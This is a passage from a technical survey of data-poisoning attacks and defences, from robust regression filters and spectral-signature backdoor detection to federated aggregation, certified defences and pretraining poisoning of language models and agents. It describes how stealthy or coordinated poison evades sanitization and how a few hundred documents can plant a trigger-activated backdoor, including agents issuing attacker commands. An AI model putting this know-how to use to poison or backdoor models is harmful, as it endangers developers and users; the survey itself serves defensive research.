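A real defender does not know how many points are bad, or whether any are. Müller and colleagues poisoned the three data sets from the 2018 study at ε = 4% and ran TRIM with assumed fractions from 0% to 10%. The test error was lowest when the assumed fraction was correct. When it was too low, bad points remained in the data. When it was too high, TRIM discarded the genuine points that the current model fitted worst, which may contain information that the rest of the data lack.

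This contradicts a common view that overestimating is safe. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) proposes a rival to TRIM called Proda, which also needs an assumed fraction. It recommends 20% if the true fraction is unknown, because a subset chosen too cautiously will still consist of clean, representative points. The evidence is mixed. In the retest with shuffled rows, when there was no attack, all the defences did about as well as ordinary ridge regression, apparently because the data contained many similar points. Overestimating therefore does much harm only when the data lack this redundancy.

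Proda resembles RANSAC. It draws many small random groups of points, fits a model to each, refits to the n points closest to that model, and keeps the result with the lowest error. At 20% contamination, it needs about 800,000 groups of 50 points to reduce the probability of having no clean group to 0.00001. The group size must exceed the number of covariates, so the full house data would require too many groups to be practical. Its 2020 evaluation used only the first three to eight covariates of each data set.

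Müller and colleagues instead estimate the fraction from the data. Their method, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing fractions and records the training loss each time. Discarding more points reduces the loss sharply while bad points remain, but hardly changes it once they are gone. iTrim chooses the first fraction whose loss differs from the previous fraction's by less than a fixed threshold, which is 0.001 for data scaled to between 0 and 1.

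They tested it on 26 data sets with seven kinds of model, including neural networks. TRIM assumed throughout that 14% of the points were bad, and iTrim searched for the fraction up to the same limit. iTrim had the lower error at every level of poisoning, and its advantage was biggest when few points were bad. On the warfarin data with 2% bad points, it reduced the median error of the seven models from 11.07 to 8.51, almost the same as without an attack.

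The method depends on a visible bend in the curve of training losses. The bend appears because the poisoned points have far larger residuals than the clean ones, so an attacker who keeps those residuals small can remove it.

Later versions of TRIM also require a known number of bad items. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) applies trimming to language models that learn from pairs of answers, where an attacker has reversed some of the recorded preferences. The user supplies that number, K, and with K = 0 trimming reduces to ordinary training.

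### Attacks that trade damage for stealth

The attackers considered so far want to do as much damage as possible. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue that a real attacker also wants to avoid detection, since a defender who notices an attack may throw out the whole data set. They give the attacker two aims, a large error and a low risk of detection, and an adjustable weight sets the balance between them. When stealth has more weight, the bad points stay closer to the normal scatter around the clean regression line, so each does less damage and the attacker needs more of them.

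They consider fractions up to 45%, much higher than in earlier work, because training data often come from many identical sensors, and an attacker who can break into one can break into the others with little extra effort. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

They tested TRIM, Huber regression and Sever on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. They measured the percentage by which each defence reduced the test error compared with no defence, averaged over ten random splits of the data. A negative value means that the defence increased the error.

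Even when the attacker ignored stealth, some defences helped only while fewer than about 15% of the points were poisoned, and did harm above that. Against the stealthiest attack, most defences made the model worse than it was with no defence. Huber regression did poorly at every level of stealth on all the data sets except the appliances one.

A negative result means that the defended model did worse than an undefended one under the same attack, because the defence discarded useful points and kept harmful ones. In one synthetic example, TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the bad ones. Stealthy attacks do less damage to an undefended model, so a negative result against them doesn't mean that they produce the largest errors overall.

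The settings also made the task harder for the defences. Because the attacks poisoned up to 45% of the points, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set TRIM and Sever to reject 40% in every test. When only 5% of the points are bad, this discards more than a third of the clean data. When 45% are bad, at least 8% of the remaining points are bad even if the defence rejects only bad ones. Part of the harm at low fractions may therefore come from overestimating the number of bad points, an effect that Müller and colleagues measured.

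Another synthetic example avoids this problem. The covariate is uniform between −5 and 5, the true slope is 0.8, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.2, and TRIM is told the exact number of bad points. It removed them all at 20% contamination but missed some from about 24% upwards. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think that at those levels the bad points pulled the first fit so far towards themselves that the clean points had residuals at least as large. Sorting by residual then no longer separates the two groups.

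### BayesClean

The defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose, BayesClean, does not need an assumed fraction. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution for the coefficients instead of a single estimate. The prediction at x is then also a distribution, with variance

s(x)² = τ² + xᵀSx,

where τ² is the estimated noise variance and S is the covariance matrix that describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. With clean data, the second term shrinks as the sample grows. Bad points that do not fit the same line as the clean ones increase the residuals, and so increase τ². The method has three steps:

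1. Fit the Bayesian model to all the data, estimating τ² along the way.
2. For each point, compute the predicted response and its standard deviation s(x).
3. Keep the points close to their predictions and train the final model on them.

In the experiments, "close" meant within half a predictive standard deviation. The method flags points between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations for inspection, but the researchers simply rejected those as well. They used the same limits for all data sets and fractions. (The printed formula compares absolute values of responses, and would reject points exactly on the fitted line when the prediction is clearly negative. The description in the text, a band around the prediction, makes more sense.)

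BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when a small fraction of the points were poisoned, and did better than most of them once that fraction passed 20–30%, including under stealthy attacks. Its benefit was also steadier, and sometimes grew with the fraction. In the synthetic example, it still filtered out the poisoned points when they made up 30% of the data.

Its limits follow from the same design. The fixed band replaces the assumed fraction with another assumption, and a strict one: if the noise is normal and there is no attack, only about 38% of the clean points lie within half a standard deviation of the line. The band is also centred on a fit that the bad points have already moved. Suppose that fit is slightly wrong, that only clean points remain inside the band, and that the band extends c clean standard deviations to either side. The new fit then keeps a share

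2cφ(c)/(2Φ(c) − 1)

of the old error, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. For c = 0.5 that is 92%, so removing every bad point would correct almost nothing. If poisoning has tripled the predictive standard deviation, c is 1.5 and the share falls to 45%. This may be why the defence sometimes helps more when more of the data are bad.

Another limit is that the attacker did not know about BayesClean. Results from classification suggest that this matters. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* presents attacks that get past a broad range of common filters, including those based on training loss, as in TRIM, and on singular vectors, as in Sever. With 3% bad data, the attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on a set of film reviews.

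### A small trusted data set

Checking some data by hand gives a defender information that no filter can provide. In the example with 950 zeros, the slopes 1 and −1 fit the poisoned data equally well, but a single trusted point with a nonzero covariate would show which is correct.

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, turn this idea into an algorithm called DUTI. They assume that the covariates are correct and that some responses may be wrong, and look for the smallest changes to the responses that would make the trained model agree with the trusted items. Let δᵢ be the change to response i. For a model fitted to the changed responses, DUTI minimises the sum of

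- the average squared error on the trusted items, multiplied by a confidence weight
- the average squared error on the training data with the changed responses
- a penalty proportional to Σ|δᵢ|.

The penalty sets most of the δᵢ to zero, as it did for the extra error terms in Huber regression, but here the first term makes the changes explain the trusted data as well as the training data. For ridge regression, including its nonlinear kernel version, the problem is convex. DUTI solves it repeatedly, halving the penalty each time so that more points get a nonzero change. An expert then checks the points that appear first. This can expose errors that are consistent with one another and so do not look like outliers. In a toy example about hiring, two trusted cases were enough to flag the biased decisions.

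Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave DUTI trusted sets about 3% as large as the training sets:

| Data | Training points | Covariates | Trusted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 8 |
| Appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

DUTI did well on every dataset except Boston, the only one with fewer trusted items than covariates. Eight trusted items cannot determine 13 coefficients, so many wrong models fit them.

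For the appliances data, by contrast, the trusted set may be large enough to make the remaining data unnecessary. If the linear model holds and the covariates are roughly normal, least squares on 296 clean points with 16 covariates has an expected squared error about 6% above the best possible. Zhang and colleagues designed DUTI for cases where there are too few trusted items to train on, such as the loan data, which has 101 trusted items for 88 covariates. A model trained on the trusted items alone would have been a useful comparison.

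BayesClean's main practical advantage is that it needs no trusted data, which is expensive because experts usually have to verify each item. DUTI keeps its advantage only as long as the attacker cannot access the trusted set.

### The theorems' assumptions

The 2026 results do not contradict the guarantees for robust regression, because the tests violate several of their conditions.

One is the size of ε. The proof for TORRENT holds only if it discards less than 1/65 of the points, and the sum-of-squares proof tolerates only a few bad points in 100,000 for normal covariates. In Sever's proof, the bad points remaining plus the clean points removed can total 10εn, which is the entire sample at ε = 10%. Even where Sever's stopping rule applies, it limits only the average clean gradient at the final fit and is not guaranteed to find every bad point. That limit is eight times as high at ε = 40%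 as at 1%, so the theorem permits a lot of undetected damage at high fractions.

The samples are also too small. For the appliance data with ε = 10%, Sever's regression theorem requires about 100 million points, ignoring constants, but the sample has 9,868.

Real covariates often violate the moment conditions as well. Suppose a column equals 1 for the 1% of houses in some category and 0 for the rest. The ratio of its fourth moment to its squared second moment is 100, compared with 3 for a normal covariate with mean zero. Hypercontractivity is meant to exclude such cases, where nearly all the information about a coefficient comes from 1% of the data.

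The tested version of Sever also differs from the one in the theorem, which stops when the gradients' variance is small and so might remove nothing under a stealthy attack. The tested version always removed 40% of the points, so the harm it did at low poisoning fractions is evidence more against the 40% setting than against filtering by gradients.

TRIM's theorem assumes only that the defender knows the number of bad points and can find the exact minimiser. The synthetic example met the first condition, and TRIM still failed when about 24% of the points were bad. At that fraction, the theorem guarantees that the mean squared error on about 68% of the clean points is at most 1.46 times the clean loss. It doesn't limit the error on the other 32%, so a badly tilted line can satisfy the bound.

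## Poisoned data in neural networks and language models

A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but does what an attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, such as a small mark on an image or an unusual phrase in a text. TRIM was meant to stop attacks that make predictions worse in general, but robust regression can miss a backdoor entirely because the backdoor leaves ordinary predictions unchanged.

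Suppose a linear regression predicts house prices from a table of 1,000 sales, in which a column z is zero in every genuine record. An attacker adds one record with z = 1 and a price one million dollars above what the other records would predict. Least squares gives z a coefficient of one million and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the bad record has a residual of zero. Huber regression therefore gives it full weight, and a zero residual does not lead TRIM to drop it. Sever gives it a score of zero, because a point's gradient is its residual times its covariates. Predictions for genuine houses do not change, but anyone who sets z to 1 can add a million dollars to a valuation.

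An analyst would find the bad record in a table by looking at column z, but images and text vary so much that a small trigger is hard to see in the raw data.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore apply the variance filter to a network's internal features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes from each input. If the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, training should amplify it, so it ought to stand out more in the features than in the pixels. The defence has five steps:

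1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each label, collect the feature vectors of the training examples with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Score each example as the filter does, along the direction in which these vectors vary most.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

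The method examines each label separately because the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. A marked photograph of a plane labeled "bird" only has to stand out from the photographs of birds.

Tran and colleagues prove that a threshold along this direction separates nearly all the poisoned examples from nearly all the clean ones if the two groups' average features are at least σ√(6/ε) apart. σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction, and ε is the fraction of examples with that label that are poisoned. The required distance is about 11σ at ε = 5% and about 24.5σ at 1%. It grows as ε shrinks because a smaller share of poisoned examples must lie further out to dominate the variance.

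They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. They poisoned one class by adding 250 or 500 marked images wrongly labeled as belonging to it. In the main results, the poisoned networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and nearly 100% of marked test images. One round of filtering left at most 57 poisoned images and usually fewer than ten. After retraining, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained only on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%, even though the filter discards 3,750 images in total when it assumes 250 poisoned ones per class.

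The same filter failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues also tried techniques from the robust optimisation literature, which includes Sever, but these did not reliably find the poisoned images.

### Later tests of the filter

The theorem applies only if the poisoned features lie far from the clean ones, which an attacker can try to prevent. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on groups of 800 images, including 100 poisoned images with features close to those of the genuine ones. The filter flagged 135 images in each group, but for most pairs of classes none of these was poisoned. *CatBack* (2025) reports that the filter failed in more than 75% of cases on tabular data, even with the best settings tried.

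Removing most of the poisoned data may not be enough either. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) poisoned 5,407 recordings of spoken words. A filter removed 70% of them, along with 43% of the clean recordings. The roughly 1,600 poisoned recordings that remained were still enough for the attack to succeed 99.5% of the time.

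Their own defence learns features without using the labels, groups similar recordings, and discards those whose label differs from the majority in their group. It removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings and cut the attack's success rate to 0.25%. However, it relies on poisoned recordings having the wrong labels, so it would detect few of them in an attack that used correct labels.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied models that summarise Python functions. The backdoor made the models give a fixed, false description of any function containing a trigger. The researchers tried 28 settings of the filter against three kinds of trigger, each at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Against an undefended model, all nine attacks succeeded every time.

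The usual setting for code scores examples along ten directions instead of one. It stopped all three attacks at a 1% poisoning rate, but four of the six attacks at higher rates still succeeded at least 98% of the time. With the best setting for each attack, the success rates of these four fell to 4%, 28%, 42% and 99%. Le and colleagues found those settings by retraining the model and measuring the attack, so a defender could not have chosen them in advance. No setting was best at every poisoning rate, since more directions helped at 1% and fewer helped slightly at 5% and 10%.

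The share of poisoned examples that the filter removed predicted poorly whether the attack would fail (rank correlation 0.31), while the share of clean examples in the remaining data predicted it much better (0.76). This fits the speech result, where the outcome depended on how much poison remained.

Hiding poisoned data from a filter can make an attack less reliable or easier to detect elsewhere. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in images, features and the network's parameters. No attack left the smallest trace in all three. The one with the smallest trace in the features succeeded at least 60% of the time in only two of its eight configurations. The attacks that changed the images least tended to leave larger traces in the parameters. Each of the ten defences tested worked better against some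 attacks than others, which suggests that defenders should look for more than one kind of trace.

### Robust averages in distributed training

Hospitals or phone users can train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current parameters, each participant computes an update from its own data (typically an average gradient), and the server averages the updates. A single malicious participant can move this average anywhere. Peva Blanchard and three co-authors pointed out in 2017 that the same is true of any fixed weighted average.

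The server can instead combine the updates with a robust average, such as the median of each parameter (the coordinatewise median), the trimmed mean of each parameter, or the geometric median. It can compute the geometric median by repeatedly averaging the updates, weighting each one in inverse proportion to its distance from the current estimate, much as in iteratively reweighted least squares.

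Both medians limit the damage as long as the malicious share is below one half. The trimmed mean does so as long as the malicious share is no larger than the share it drops at each end. Within these limits, the attackers can still shift the result. The table gives the largest shift when there are many participants and the honest updates are normally distributed with standard deviation s in each of p parameters. The unit, s√p, is the typical distance of an honest update from the honest average. The figures for the trimmed mean assume that it drops exactly the malicious share at each end, and those for the geometric median assume that p is large.

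| Malicious share | Coordinatewise median | Trimmed mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.89 |

Attackers can cause these shifts without sending conspicuous updates. If 20% of participants are malicious, they can move the median for a parameter by the full 0.32s if they all send values more than 0.32s above the true average, as 37.5% of honest participants also do. The attackers can also push in the same direction every round, while the honest participants' random errors tend to cancel over time. In 2019, Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg used small, coordinated shifts of this kind to defeat several robust averages, including the trimmed mean. Their attack could seriously degrade an image classifier, or plant a backdoor in it without hurting its accuracy.

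More data per participant reduces s and therefore the possible damage. With 100 times as many examples each, s falls to a tenth. But this holds only if all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution. Suppose 60 honest phones send an update of +1 for a parameter and 40 send −1.5 because their owners speak another language. The mean is 0 and the median is +1, so taking the median discards the minority's updates even though nobody is attacking.

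### Certified defences

Testing a defence against known attacks does not show how much damage a better attack could do. A certified defence comes with an upper bound on the damage from any attack of a specified kind. Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang derived such a bound for linear classifiers in 2017. Their defence discards every point outside a permitted region, such as points too far from the centre of their class, and trains on the rest.

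Let L(θ) be the average loss of parameters θ on n clean points and ℓ(θ; z) the loss on a single point z. If the attacker adds εn points, all within F, the clean loss of the fitted model is at most

min over θ of [L(θ) + ε · max over z in F of ℓ(θ; z)].

The fitted model minimises the combined loss on clean and bad points, so its combined loss is no higher than that of any other θ. The loss of that θ on each bad point is at most its maximum loss over F. If a defender finds parameters with a clean loss of 0.10 and a loss of at most 2 anywhere in F, then adding 3% bad points cannot raise the fitted model's clean loss above 0.10 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.16.

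Steinhardt and colleagues found that two image data sets were fairly safe under this kind of defence, but that 3% bad data could raise the test error on a set of film reviews from 12% to 23%. The simple bound above also requires F to be fixed in advance. If the defender computes the class centres from poisoned data, the attacker can move F. The later attacks that raised the error on film reviews to 29% evaded common filters partly by placing the bad points close together, so that each looked normal next to the others.

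The bound also assumes that training finds the best possible fit, which is realistic for linear classifiers but not for deep networks. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) instead follow training step by step, computing a region that contains every set of parameters it could reach under any permitted change to the data. If every set of parameters in the region gives the same prediction for an input, no permitted attack can change that prediction.

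Suppose the program limits the length of each example's gradient to 1, much as Huber's ψ limits a residual, and averages 100 gradients per step with a step size of 0.1. Replacing one example per step can then directly move the parameters by at most 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.002 per step, or 2 over 1,000 steps. The true effect may be smaller or larger, because changing the parameters also changes all the later gradients, and the method has to allow for both. Its regions can therefore be much larger than what an attacker could reach, so it may fail to certify a safe model.

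Another certified method divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. An added example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 700 of 1,000 models vote for one label and 300 for another, an attacker needs at least 200 poisoned examples to force a tie. This guarantee applies to each input separately, including inputs with a trigger. The drawback is the computation needed to train and run so many models, each of which is trained on only a small part of the data.

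### Backdoors from 250 documents

Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size.

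The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. Half of the models trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the following shares for them:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share falls more than twentyfold from the first row to the last, but the attack works about equally well. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

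The house-price example shows how the number of bad records can matter more than their share of the data. Suppose m bad records have z = 1, and ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared coefficient to the sum of squared errors. If the other coefficients stay the same, the coefficient of z is m/(m + λ) times one million dollars. When λ = 100, that is $500,000 with 100 bad records and about $714,000 with 250. The number of clean records does not appear in the formula because z is zero in all of them. A language model is far more complicated, and its clean training data do have some effect. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. But training on text without the trigger does little to directly correct the model's response to the trigger.

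Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this in agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set and used only clean data in later stages. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts. The rate was 52% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 0.6 billion.

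With the less effective trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data), the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full rate. The finding that 250 documents are enough may therefore apply only to simple behaviours such as producing gibberish, though the 1.4% and 20% figures each come from a single training run.

An attacker must also get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that earlier work focused on a few sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. The paper traces poisoned content from ordinary web pages through crawling and filtering to the finished model. According to Hu and colleagues, it found that such content can get through realistic data pipelines.

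### Average error and rare inputs

A contamination fraction of 0.00016% is far below the levels in the earlier sections, and by the standards of robust regression such data are practically clean. If we ignore constants, an error of order σ√ε, as in Sever's guarantee, is about 0.0013σ at this ε, and an error of the optimal order, σε, is 0.0000016σ.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much contamination harms a language model's predictions of clean text. Using larger shares of corrupted text than backdoor attacks need, they found that the harm grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, ε. They proved that this power is normally 2 if the loss depends smoothly on ε and is curved in every direction at the clean optimum, but the powers in their experiments were not whole numbers.

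To explain this, they analyse a regression with heavy-tailed covariates and a cap on each point's influence. A higher cap keeps more information from rare clean points but lets each bad point shift the estimate more, and the best cap depends on ε. For one choice of tail, the average harm scales as ε^(4/3) if data are plentiful and as ε^0.6 if the number of covariates grows in proportion to the sample size. At ε = 0.00016%, ε² is about 3 × 10⁻¹² and ε^0.6 is about 0.0003, so the average harm is tiny even with the smaller power, up to constants.

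These guarantees don't rule out a backdoor because they limit only the average error on clean data. Suppose the error on any input lies between 0 and 1, and the trigger occurs in a share r of clean inputs. If the average error is at most δ, the error on inputs with the trigger can still be as high as δ/r, or 1 if that is smaller. If the trigger occurs in one clean document in a billion, a model with an average error of one in a million could fail on every document that contains it. The average would have to be below one in a billion to rule this out. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, no limit on the average error can rule it out.

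In the house-price regression, r is zero. Prediction error is an average over genuine houses, all with z = 0, so it is the same whether the coefficient of z is zero or a million. Theorems about the coefficients don't apply, because they require the clean covariates to vary in every direction, and z doesn't vary in the clean data. The language model experiments are consistent with this. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests before the later training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. In tests without the trigger, poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

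Filtering would have to be nearly perfect to stop a large attack. If 100 poisoned documents are too few to succeed, a filter must remove 60% of them when there are 250, but 96% when there are 2,500. Majority voting among models trained on separate parts of the data protects individual inputs, but 250 documents could change 250 votes, so the leading answer would need a margin of more than 500. That takes at least 501 models, even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would give each about 0.5 billion, less than a twentieth of what the 600-million-parameter model in the table above trained on.

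Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to control what an agent does by running it with few permissions, screening its commands before they take effect, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These checks don't require anyone to know the trigger, because the agent has to issue the harmful command before it can do damage. They would not help against a backdoor that only changes what a model writes.
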